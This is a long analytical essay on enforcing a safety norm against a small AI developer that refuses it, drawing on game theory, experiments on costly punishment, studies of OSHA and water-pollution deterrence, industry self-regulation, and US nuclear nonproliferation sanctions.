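Kleiman's remedy is for the authority to announce the order in which it will punish violators. If it says that it will punish Al whenever both men violate, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator, so he complies too. The authority needs no extra capacity and ends up punishing nobody. The same reasoning extends to any number of people. Kleiman and Kilmer found that such concentrated enforcement needs less punishment than random enforcement to tip a population into compliance, especially if warnings come first.

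Chassang and colleagues proved a version of this for taxes. In their model, a government can audit only a fraction of taxpayers, an audit recovers only the tax owed, and taxpayers can settle beforehand at a price the government sets. If the government audits 5 percent of them at random, the settlement price in equilibrium can be anything from 5 percent of the tax owed to all of it, depending on what taxpayers expect each other to do. If it instead announces the order in which it will audit people, everyone settles for close to the full amount, even if it can audit only one person. The first person on the list settles because they would otherwise certainly be audited, and the next person then faces the same choice.

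This chain breaks if some people on the list cannot or will not comply under any threat. If a fraction q of a large number of taxpayers cannot settle, the share of the list that settles when able is the audit capacity divided by q. With a capacity of 5 percent and a q of 20 percent, only those in the top quarter of the list settle when able. The group of ten has the same weakness, but it fares better because its penalty is five times the gain from refusing. If each member has a 0.1 probability of being unable to comply, all who can comply do so. At 0.2, only the first eight on the list comply when able, at 0.3 the first five, and at 0.5 the first three.

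A small refuser that is certain not to give way should therefore go at the bottom of the list. If it were at the top, the group would use its only penalty on it in every period, and the other nine could refuse at no risk. Putting it at the bottom keeps the threat on the other nine, so they comply, and the penalty then falls on the small refuser because there is nobody else to punish. Chassang and colleagues' rule for unequal taxpayers gives the same order. It ranks people by the amount they owe divided by the chance that they cannot settle, which puts a stubborn actor whose compliance is worth little last on both counts. A coalition that follows this logic would punish a tiny developer while everyone else complies, but would switch to a large one as soon as one refused. It therefore needs a penalty it can redirect quickly, and inspectors are easier to redirect than a trade ban.

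An announced order may look unfair, since it treats two identical refusers differently. Chassang and colleagues reply that it treats everyone who complies identically, and that no one is treated unequally if the threat works. States might still object to being named on a list. Boston's police did not name anyone in Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang violence in the mid-1990s. They told gang members at a meeting that dedicated officers would pursue the first few gang murders after a certain date, so no gang wanted to be the first. Chassang and colleagues report that a later evaluation, covering dozens of cities and more than 20 years, found a significant effect on homicides. The programme also involved respected members of the community, so the ordering of cases may explain only part of the effect.

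More direct evidence comes from Peru. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2022), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, worked with a district of Lima to collect property tax from 13,432 taxpayers. Under the new method, the district ranked people by how much it expected to collect for the effort required, threatened a small batch, and moved to the next batch as people paid. In an earlier summary, the researchers report that they randomly assigned households to the old or the new method, and that the new one raised revenue by 9.4 percent over five months. A later estimate, from a statistical model of taxpayers' behaviour, was 11.3 percent for the same number of collection actions. These gains are useful but far short of the complete compliance the theory predicts. They also came from threatening each household directly, so they are little evidence of whether people pay because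 they saw a neighbour punished.

Laboratory results also fall short of the theory. In Chassang and colleagues' experiment, announced priorities produced more settlement than random audits, but less than predicted, and players facing random audits did not consistently end up in the bad equilibrium. Telling players where they stood on the list, given who had already settled, helped more than telling them what share of the group had settled. People evidently find it hard to reason through a long chain of other people's decisions, so a coalition may need to tell each member plainly that it would be next in line for punishment.

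### Fining only the worst offender

A group can also punish whoever behaves worst, without using a list. Police on a busy motorway often stop only the fastest car, so a driver can avoid a ticket by being the second fastest. In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) turned this into a mechanism they call a hired gun, which fines the lowest contributor just enough that this person would rather have been the second lowest.

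The test involved 192 people in groups of four. Each player had five tokens per period. A player earned $3 for each token kept, while each token given to the group earned all four members $2 each. Giving a token therefore cost the player $1 on balance and gained the group $5. Including a fixed $1, each player earned $16 if nobody gave anything and $41 if everybody gave everything.

The hired gun mechanism fines the lowest contributor $3 more than that player's advantage over the second lowest. If all four players give the same amount but less than five tokens, it fines each of them $3. When all give nothing, a player who gives one token instead loses $1 but avoids the $3 fine, and so ends up $2 better off. The others then want to give more than that player, and contributions stop rising only when everyone gives five tokens and the mechanism fines nobody.

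In the first ten periods, without punishment, players gave an average of 1.56 tokens and earned $23.82. The experimenters then introduced one of three forms of punishment for ten more periods. They imposed the hired gun on some groups, let others hire it for a combined $2, and let members of the rest pay $1 to take $3 from one another.

| Punishment in the last ten periods | Tokens given (out of 5) | Net earnings per person | Cost of punishment per person |
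|---|---|---|---|
| Hired gun, imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 | $1.06 |
| Hired gun, if the group pays for it | 4.16 | $35.44 | $1.35 |
| Members punish each other | 4.11 | $30.69 | $5.86 |

Players who could punish each other contributed almost as much as players who could hire an enforcer, but they wasted far more on punishment. In another set of sessions, players who could do both spent about a quarter as much on punishing each other as players who had no enforcer to hire.

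The hired gun's advantage over mutual punishment shrank in the last five periods of the main comparison, and each version had only three or four sessions. The enforcer was a computer, which never took bribes, made mistakes or favoured a friend. There is good evidence that a predictable central penalty wastes less than private retaliation, but the size of the saving with a human enforcer is much less certain.

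Andreoni and Gee expect the fines to be small, because the lowest and second-lowest contributions should be close together. But the fine would be large for a single actor that refuses outright while everyone else complies. In their game, a player who gives nothing while the others give five tokens each is $15 ahead before the fine, which is then $18, the largest the mechanism imposes. The rule also fines everyone who ties for last place, so ten outright refusers would require ten fines and could overwhelm an enforcer that can impose only one.

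The mechanism works best if members can comply to different degrees and the enforcer can compare them, as with how thoroughly they test for safety. Even then, all members may comply at the same low level. *Strategic Enforcement*, a law-review article, describes violators who reduce their violations to a uniform level and stay there, because the authorities pursue only those who violate more than the others. Andreoni and Gee prevent this by fining everyone when all contribute the same inadequate amount, so the enforcer must be ready to penalise the whole group.

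### Who pays for punishment?

A group that is able to punish a refuser may still not do so. Suppose nineteen members can punish a refuser at a total cost of 10, and this would prevent harm of 19 spread equally among them. If they all share the cost, each bears 0.53 and avoids harm of 1. But a member that declines to contribute still avoids the harm if the others go ahead, and their shares rise only to 0.56. Each member therefore has a reason to decline, and if enough do, this second-order free riding leaves the refuser unpunished.

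Paying for the hired gun was itself a public good, yet Andreoni and Gee's groups did so 85 percent of the time, and nine times out of ten they paid more than they needed to. The price was tiny compared with the expected gain of about $25 per person. The payment rule also removed much of the risk, because any two of the four players could cover the cost and everyone got their money back if the group fell short. States could copy the refund by agreeing to a sanction that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. The low price is harder to copy, since a real sanction may cost the states that impose it more than they expect to gain.

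In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed another remedy, a "metanorm" of punishing those who fail to punish. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes and rebuilds his two computer simulations. In both, 20 agents repeatedly decide whether to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9. Each agent has a level of boldness, which determines how readily it defects, and a level of vengefulness, which is its chance of punishing a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the more successful agents multiply, the least successful disappear, and a few traits mutate.

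In Axelrod's first simulation, the norm collapsed. Vengeful agents lost points by punishing defectors, while everyone benefited from the punishment, so forgiving agents did better and multiplied. Once few punishers remained, bold agents prospered by defecting. In the second simulation, Axelrod added a metanorm: an agent that saw another overlook a defection could also punish the agent that overlooked it, giving up 2 points to take away 9. All five runs ended with the norm in place.

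Those runs lasted only 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, using computing power that was not available in 1986. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run. As defection becomes rare, other agents are unlikely to see the few defections that still happen, and an agent that lets one go unpunished is unlikely to be caught. Agents then lose nothing by forgiving, so forgiveness spreads. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance while nobody defects, because it makes no difference to anyone's payoff. When someone eventually defects, too few agents are willing to punish them.

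The metanorm also owed its early success to extreme penalties. An agent could gain at most 3 from defecting in a round, but the others could take up to 3,078 from it for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for not punishing, and what agents lost by imposing it, to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, and the norm collapsed quickly. But it nearly always survived when they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10. Agents then defected often enough for the others to notice who was failing to punish, which kept vengefulness high.

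This last result suggests that an occasional visible refusal might help a coalition, by giving its members practice in punishing and showing who is unwilling to take part. Punishing a small refuser would provide that practice with little sacrifice. But the result depends on the assumption that one trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing those who overlook them. A government may readily condemn a tiny refuser and still decline to quarrel with an ally that won't join in. If separate traits govern the two kinds of punishing, members that follow the norm and leave all the punishing to others do best, and Galan and Izquierdo think the norm is then unlikely to last.

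### Forgiveness as a threat to the norm

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson generalized the idea in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their evolutionary model, a strategy of cooperating, punishing anyone who doesn't, and punishing anyone who fails to punish can be stable once it is common. Game theorists build equilibria on the same principle. In the group of nineteen, the members could treat anyone that withholds its 0.53 as a refuser, and a penalty slightly larger than 0.53 would be enough to make it contribute. They would treat a member that declined to impose that penalty the same way, and so on. If everyone expects the rule to hold, nobody withholds anything and the further penalties never have to be imposed.

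The phrase "or anything else" in their title means that the same arrangement can stabilise any costly behaviour, including one that benefits nobody. If every member of a coalition punishes for fear of the others, its unity is not evidence that the rule is worth keeping. Members could go on penalising developers for skipping a test that all of them privately consider useless.

Such equilibria also assume that the parties will carry out a punishment that hurts them all, even though they could agree to drop it. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin examined this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). It applies to the two-developer game, where each developer threatens to answer one breach by skipping the safety condition for ever. Carrying out the threat would leave both with 1 a year instead of 2, so either could propose a fresh start and both would gain by accepting. If they foresee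 this, neither fears the retaliation.

A punishment is less likely to be renegotiated if those who impose it don't gain by calling it off. Suppose the developer that skipped the condition must keep it for a year while the other skips it. The offender gained 1 by skipping (3 instead of 2) and loses 2 during the punishment (0 instead of 2). If it gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's, it has no reason to offend or to delay its punishment. The other developer earns 3 instead of 2 in that year, so it would lose by forgiving.

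This remedy is a poor fit for a safety norm because it has the injured party skip its own tests. Compensation would work better. Coalition members who only lose sales have a constant reason to lift the sanction, but those who take over the refuser's customers or share the fines it pays would lose something by lifting it. The design requires the offender to accept its penance, and an actor that never accepted the norm has little reason to do so. A group of nineteen may also find it harder than a pair to agree on forgiveness, although a few important members can end a sanction by no longer applying it.

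### What people do when punishment costs them money

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that many people will pay to punish a stranger they will never meet again, which nobody should do if people care only about their own payoff. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per period, and every token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. After seeing what the others had contributed, members could pay to reduce one another's income. When the same four stayed together, contributions fell towards zero without punishment. With punishment, they rose towards the full 20, and about four in five members contributed everything by the last period.

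Members of a fixed group might punish because they expect it to benefit them in later periods. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed that motive by having 240 students play in groups of four and reshuffling the groups so that no two people met twice. A player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. More than four in five players punished someone at least once, and in about three quarters of cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last period with punishment, 78 percent of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while 76 percent contributed 5 or fewer in the last period without it.

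People's readiness to punish makes second-order free riding a less serious problem than the theory implies, but it also makes punishment wasteful. Most of the short experiments that Andreoni and Gee review, including both of Fehr and Gächter's, found that punishment raised contributions but lowered net earnings at first. In one experiment that kept the same groups together for 50 periods, punishment raised net earnings. Earnings fell sharply when players could retaliate against those who had punished them. When players saw each other's contributions only through a noisy signal, punishment reduced even the contributions, which matters for any safety condition whose breach is hard to verify.

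In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber and colleagues tested whether punishing benefits the punisher. They had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for an uncertain number of rounds. In some sessions players could only cooperate or defect, while in others they could also pay 1 to take 4 from their partner. The option to punish raised cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most punished least. Part of this correlation may arise because players unlucky enough to have partners who kept defecting both earned less and punished more. The pairs also had no bystanders, so the experiment could not show whether punishers benefit from their reputation with others. Even so, it gives a coalition member little reason to expect to profit personally from volunteering as the enforcer.

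Some people punish those who contribute. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the four-person game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players punished low contributors almost exclusively. In Muscat and Athens, they often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishing contributors was more common where surveys showed weaker norms of civic cooperation and less trust in the rule of law. Revenge is one likely motive, since high contributors are often the ones who punish. A small refuser can do little harm to its punishers, but its friends may be able to retaliate. Members that resent an eager enforcer may also punish it, which would leave the coalition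 without its most willing punisher.

### From four equals to one small refuser

These experiments only partly resemble the case of a small refuser. In Andreoni and Gee's game, a player who gives nothing costs each of the other three $10, about a quarter of what they could have earned, which gives them good reason to be angry. A small refuser does the others almost no harm, so ordinary resentment may not be enough to make them punish it.

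The small actor may also have too little to lose. Andreoni and Gee cite experiments suggesting that punishment raises both contributions and earnings only if the target loses at least 3 for each 1 the punisher spends. By that standard, a sanction that costs a coalition 10 should cost the refuser at least 30. Losing access to advanced chips might cost a small AI developer that much, but a fine that large might exceed everything it owns. The ratio comes from games in which players have similar incomes, so it is only a rough guide here.

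Total contributions can rise because the punished player gives more next time, or because the others give more once they have seen the punishment or know that it is possible. Most of the results combine these effects. The first period after a rule change partly separates them, because players choose their contributions before anyone has paid a fine. Andreoni and Gee found that contributions jumped as soon as they imposed the hired gun, which must be an effect of the announced threat. Their main results generally held in that first period alone.

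Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser's *Punish in Public* (2011) came closer to isolating the effect of seeing someone else punished. It used a public goods game with a mild, centrally imposed penalty and varied who learned of it. In one version only the punished player knew, while in the other the whole group saw that someone had been penalized, but not who. Contributions were higher when the group could see. Since the penalty was the same in both versions, its visibility made the difference, perhaps by reminding everyone what the group expected of them. But the punished player also knew that the others had seen the penalty, so some of the effect may have come from changes in that player's own behavior.

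The finding fits criminologists' advice. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of policing programmes, treats general deterrence as dependent on communicating the threat to the people it is meant to deter, and quotes an older description of deterrence as "a form of advertising". A coalition that settles quietly with a small actor that refuses the norm may secure that actor's compliance but lose most of the deterrent effect on everyone else.

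A closer test would give one player a much smaller endowment than the rest, have that player openly refuse to contribute, and randomly vary whether the group punishes the refusal. It would then measure only what the other players contribute. None of the experiments described here did this, so they provide much stronger support for an announced and visible threat than for making an example of the weakest member.

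## Do other firms comply better after one firm is penalised?

Regulators penalise one firm at a time and keep records on its neighbours, so their data can show how firms behave after another firm is punished. The laboratory games could not show this. The best records cover workplace safety and water pollution in the United States. They are the closest measured evidence for AI developers, though the punished firms had broken a binding law and many had put people in danger.

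### A fine that the neighbours read about

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces US workplace safety rules but can inspect very few workplaces. In 2016 the rules covered about 8 million workplaces, and OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about one inspection in a hundred led to penalties that large. David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

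The effect of such publicity is usually hard to measure, because the worst offenders differ from other firms and their neighbours may differ too. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) addresses this by comparing later inspections near sites with penalties just above the cutoff with later inspections near sites just below it. A site with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, and OSHA never announced the cutoff, so managers had no reason to negotiate a penalty below it. Which of the two sites ended up in the newspaper was therefore close to random.

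In a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) studied a rule that regional offices should issue a press release when a firm's penalty was above a cutoff. When a site's penalty was above the cutoff, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at other sites in the same sector within 5 km. But the offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per visit. This is a 73 percent reduction from the average of 2.36 at sites near firms just below the cutoff. The improvement lasted for the three years Johnson followed, and there were fewer accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital.

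When Johnson repeated the analysis with false cutoffs, the effect disappeared. He also looked at the years before 2009, when two regions already used the $40,000 cutoff and the others did not. Neighbours responded to penalties above $40,000 only in those two regions.

The effect weakens with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a reduction of about 36 percent within 10 km and 30 percent within 50 km. Sites in other sectors did not respond at any distance.

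In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. He explained the figure in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km and finds 30 percent fewer violations, while an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 48 percent. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30/0.48, or about 194 inspections. In the 2017 draft, Johnson estimated 40 or more, mainly because he counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km.

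Both estimates assume that an inspection affects only the site inspected. If inspections also make neighbouring firms more careful, the figure of 210 is too high. Press releases also can't replace inspections, because OSHA has to inspect a site and impose a large penalty before it has anything to publicise.

Sites on both sides of the cutoff had received almost the same penalty, so Johnson measured the added effect of publicity, not the effect of the penalty itself. His result parallels, on a larger scale and in a real-world setting, Xiao and Houser's finding that a penalty works better when the whole group can see it.

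Johnson thinks the neighbours feared the publicity more than they feared OSHA. Violations not listed in a press release fell at least as much as those that were, which suggests that managers weren't just using the release as a guide to what inspectors were looking for. The publicised sites also seem to have improved more than sites with similar penalties and no publicity, although both groups already knew that OSHA would penalise them. That comparison rests on a small sample.

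*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that sites improved only where unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to organised workers' ability to use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. A coalition should therefore expect publicly naming a small developer to have little effect on other developers if their staff and customers don't care about the norm.

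Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with such wide effects. The cutoff removes most of this problem, because those other influences should be about the same on either side of it. Foulke also pointed out that a firm with a hundred small violations and no large penalty would never appear in a release, and this objection holds. Neighbours heard about the most heavily penalised firms, which were not always the most dangerous, though they were certainly not the least. According to Johnson, the Trump administration later ended the policy.

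### One mill's fine and the rest of the state

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied the effects of fines using data on 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the data include violations whether or not an inspector had visited, unlike the OSHA data, where a violation appears only if someone inspects the site.

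Shimshack and Ward separated general from specific deterrence by estimating how a fine affected all the mills under the same regulator and how much more it affected the fined mill. In the year after a fine, the state-wide violation rate fell by about two thirds, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one.

By a rough calculation, most of the violations a fine prevents are at mills that were not fined. Twenty-three regulators oversaw the 217 mills, or about nine each, and slightly more than 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month. Counting each month a mill is in violation as one violation, a typical regulator would see about two a year, and a fine would prevent about one and a half of them. If all nine mills start with the same violation rate and respond equally to the fine, eight ninths of the prevented violations are at the mills that were not fined.

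Preventing one and a half violations is still a small effect, because the mills mostly complied already. Whether a fine was worth imposing depends on how much damage each violation did.

Fines also worked better than milder measures. Formal orders and notices of noncompliance had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine. This casts doubt on the idea that public condemnation alone could deter other firms as well as a real penalty. Perhaps fewer managers hear about an order than about a fine. Or perhaps managers heard about the orders but learned nothing from them about what a violation would cost.

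The mill study has no cutoff like Johnson's. Regulators choose when to fine, and local politics affects how strict they are, so a fine may coincide with other pressure on the mills. The data also depend on honest reporting, and a fine might lead mills to hide violations rather than prevent them. To check for this, Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference in reported compliance, even in the year after a fine. Employees also had a reason to report honestly, because they could go to prison for intentional misreporting, whereas only the company paid for excess discharges. The two-thirds figure is less secure than Johnson's 73 percent, but it bears more directly on whether a penalty on one firm changes the conduct of others.

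Shimshack and Ward (2019) later found that a sanction under the Clean Water Act deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. Regulators seldom have to carry out a threat against infrequent violators, so they deter more violations with each sanction they impose, even though these violators fear punishment no more than others do. This supports the earlier argument for aiming the main threat at members who can still be persuaded, rather than at a small refuser that will never give way.

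### What managers remember

Shimshack and Ward explain their result by the regulator's reputation, but their data on mills' behaviour don't show what managers thought. Thornton and colleagues asked managers directly. They chose eight severe penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in the second half of 2000 and telephoned officials at 233 firms in the same industries and states. In one of the cases, an executive at a Denver electroplating firm had let toxic metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years.

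Only 42 percent of the officials recognised the case from their own industry, even after the interviewer had described the offence. But 89 percent could recall a penalty against some other firm, and 63 percent said their firm had acted on its own compliance after hearing of such cases. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most firms already complied for other reasons. News of a penalty reminded them to check that their routines still worked and reassured them that complying was not foolish. It usually didn't make them think they were more likely to be punished themselves.

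In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers in electroplating and chemical companies and found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered most for compliance. On this account, each penalty adds to a general belief that the rules are enforced, and it matters little whether anyone can later name the penalised firm.

An official who complies out of fear might prefer to tell an interviewer that the firm takes its duties seriously. The survey also found that officials who could recall more penalties were more likely to report having acted, but Johnson notes that causation could run the other way, because a manager who already cares about compliance pays more attention to news about it.

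The survey and the mill study conflict less than they appear to. Shimshack and Ward treat violations as choices, but they count staff attentiveness as one of those choices. If a fine at a nearby mill prompts a manager to service the treatment plant, they will record fewer violations whether the fine frightened the manager or only served as a reminder. The mills were also large and few, so their managers may have followed each other's troubles more closely than managers in the survey did, where about 70 percent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

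Reminders cannot fully explain the response, though, because a reminder should work just as well where unions are weak, and Johnson found no effect there. Reassurance fits the failure of formal orders at least as well as fear does, because an order, unlike a fine, lets the violator keep all the money it saved. There is good evidence that other firms respond to a penalty, but how much of the response is due to fear is unsettled.

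A large developer that feels no threat from the punishment of a tiny one could still take the case as a reason to check its own safety tests. If penalties improve compliance mainly by reminding and reassuring other firms, a refuser's small size is less of a drawback for the coalition than the reputation models imply.

### Industries that police themselves

OSHA and the water regulators had legal authority, whereas a group of developers that agreed on a safety condition would be more like a trade association. The US chemical industry provides an example of an association with rules but no penalties. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry's main association began its Responsible Care programme in 1989 because the public thought badly of chemical companies. Jennifer Nash found the same motive behind other associations'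 environmental codes, which appeared only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. She also points out that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that they had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. Members were reducing their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

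The slower progress has at least two possible explanations. Firms with poor records may have joined because they had the most to gain from a respectable label, or members may have relaxed once they had it. A rule for expelling members that fell behind would help with both problems, but King and Lenox studied a programme without sanctions, so they could not observe the effect of adding them. The association later strengthened the programme, and Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, describes mandatory compliance and auditing. That change suggests voluntary promises had not been enough, though it doesn't show that penalties solved the problem.

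After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and rate one another's plants. INPO could not fine a company or close a reactor. Its dealings with Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, show what it could do instead.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board dated 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After an inspection in December 1984, INPO had warned the chief executive that performance was declining. A year later it put Peach Bottom in its lowest rating category. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and in late 1986 the rating rose one step. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant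 to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. In later interviews, staff and contractors described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

More than two years of private ratings and warnings had failed. INPO's inspectors had seen low standards and weak supervision, but outside engineers working at the plant finally reported the operators to the NRC. After the shutdown, Pate bypassed the managers and told a committee of the board in August 1987 that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. In September INPO returned the plant to its lowest category. In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and put overall responsibility on the corporate organisation. He asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the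 plant's co-owners, the heads of the NRC and every director.

Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC later gave the company the largest civil penalty ever imposed on a utility licensee (NRC, 1988).

INPO had influence over Philadelphia Electric partly because each nuclear plant's public standing depended on the others. A second serious accident anywhere could have turned people against every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees's book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this dependence. But chemical companies also shared a bad reputation, and that did not make Responsible Care effective. INPO also had the support of a regulator that could close a plant, and access to the people who could replace the managers. The insurer had required Philadelphia Electric to let it see INPO's evaluations, so a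 poor rating could reach a firm with money at stake. When the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, Pate could only insist that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The company gave way, but by then its plant had been idle for eight months on the NRC's orders.

Peach Bottom is therefore weak evidence for self-regulation that isn't backed by a state. It is also a poor comparison for a small actor that refuses safety norms, because a badly run reactor is dangerous in itself, so INPO had reason to act even if no other plant would have noticed.

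The company had removed operators and supervisors from their jobs, but nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held to account. Pate feared that managers and operators at other plants around the country would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of its operators. He had no data on whether they did. A coalition that punished only tiny developers could likewise lead bystanders to think that the rule applies only to those too weak to resist it.

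### Similar firms, repeated inspection and an accepted regulator

These results apply to developers only if bystanders see the punished firm as comparable to themselves. A safety penalty at a factory did not improve compliance in other sectors, even at neighbouring sites. The group of comparable firms need not be large, since the pulp mills responded even though each regulator oversaw only about nine of them. But those mills made similar products, discharged the same pollutants and answered to the same officials. A small developer that adapts other companies' models may have much less in common with one that trains the largest models.

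For a penalty to deter other firms, someone must also keep checking whether they comply. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year and received its discharge figures every month. OSHA inspected a far smaller share of workplaces, but Johnson's result suggests that even rare inspections can be enough when bad publicity does firms serious harm. Developers that nobody inspects have less reason to worry about being caught or about bad publicity. Without inspections, a coalition would also be unable to tell whether its sanction had kept them compliant or had only made them less open about their lapses.

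The regulators' authority will be the hardest condition to reproduce. Firms in the safety and pollution studies had little reason to doubt it. A mill manager might resent a neighbour's fine but could hardly doubt that the Clean Water Act applied to them both. A penalty can remind other firms only of a duty they already accept, and it reassures them only if they think it was deserved. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have no common regulator, and other developers might doubt the signatories' right to punish a developer that never signed.

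## Did sanctions on early nuclear programmes deter later ones?

States have no common regulator either, so when the United States set out in the 1970s to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, it could not fine other governments, but it could withhold aid, trade and arms. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these sanctions kept many governments from starting weapons programmes, even though they rarely stopped programmes already under way. Sanctions stopped existing programmes in only three of 22 cases, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*.

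Miller's work is the closest available test among states because it examines how states that were not sanctioned behaved, although a state that builds a nuclear bomb is not a small actor.

### How a successful threat can look like a failure

Miller argues that changes in American law made the threat of sanctions credible from the late 1970s. Congress responded to India's 1974 nuclear test with laws that required the government to cut off aid to countries that broke certain rules. The Symington Amendment of 1976 covered trade in equipment for enriching uranium, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 covered nuclear tests and trade in equipment for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Until then, a government that wanted a bomb could reasonably hope that the United States would overlook its programme. From the late 1970s, the United States began to impose sanctions regularly.

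A government that expected sanctions would take them into account before starting a nuclear programme. Governments that relied on the United States for their economy and security had the most to lose, so they no longer started programmes, while those with few American ties went ahead. As a result, the United States mainly imposed sanctions on the governments that sanctions hurt least.

Suppose that 25 states want a bomb and each values it at 10. Twenty of them depend on the United States and would lose 15 under sanctions, while the other five are insulated and would lose 3. Once the United States imposes sanctions, a dependent state gives up its programme, because 15 is more than 10, and an insulated state carries on. The table compares a weak threat with a credible one:

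| | Weak threat | Credible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sanctions for a state that starts | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss for a dependent state | 3 | 12 |
| Dependent states that start | 20 | 0 |
| Insulated states that start | 5 | 5 |
| States under sanctions | 5 | 4 |
| States that give up under sanctions | 4 | 0 |
| Apparent success rate | 80% | 0% |
| Programmes that continue | 21 | 5 |

The credible threat of sanctions prevents or ends far more programmes than imposed sanctions do, so counting only the sanctions imposed would make the policy appear to have stopped working.

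The success rate of sanctions can even rise because the threat of them deters fewer states. If two dependent states wrongly believe that the chance of sanctions is still 20 percent, they start programmes and then give up when the United States punishes them. Sanctions then succeed in two of six cases, whereas they would have succeeded in none of four if the threat had deterred both states. Miller explains South Korea and Taiwan this way, since both started their programmes before the new laws and did not expect sanctions. He also allows for governments that expect sanctions but underestimate how much they will hurt. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after many countries imposed sanctions together, a heavier penalty than the United States could have imposed alone.

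The problem also arises in research on sanctions outside the nuclear field. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, objected that earlier research had looked only at sanctions that governments imposed. He jointly estimated whether a government imposes a sanction and whether the sanction works, and found that the two were linked.

### What Miller found

Miller studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and compiled his own list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. In his book, he attributes a state's dependence on the United States to trade, economic and military aid, and American troops on its territory. Dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once American sanctions laws were in place. In his doctoral dissertation (2014), he concludes that this deterrent effect "largely accounts" for the decline in proliferation over time. Brown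 University's profile of his research, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that only Iran and Iraq started programmes after 1980, and neither depended much on the United States.

In his reply to the reviewers, Miller lists four states that started nuclear programmes between 1970 and 1976 (Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa), compared with two in the last twenty years of his sample. Several possible causes of this slowdown changed at about the same time, and with so few programmes to study, a statistical model can't estimate precisely how much each contributed.

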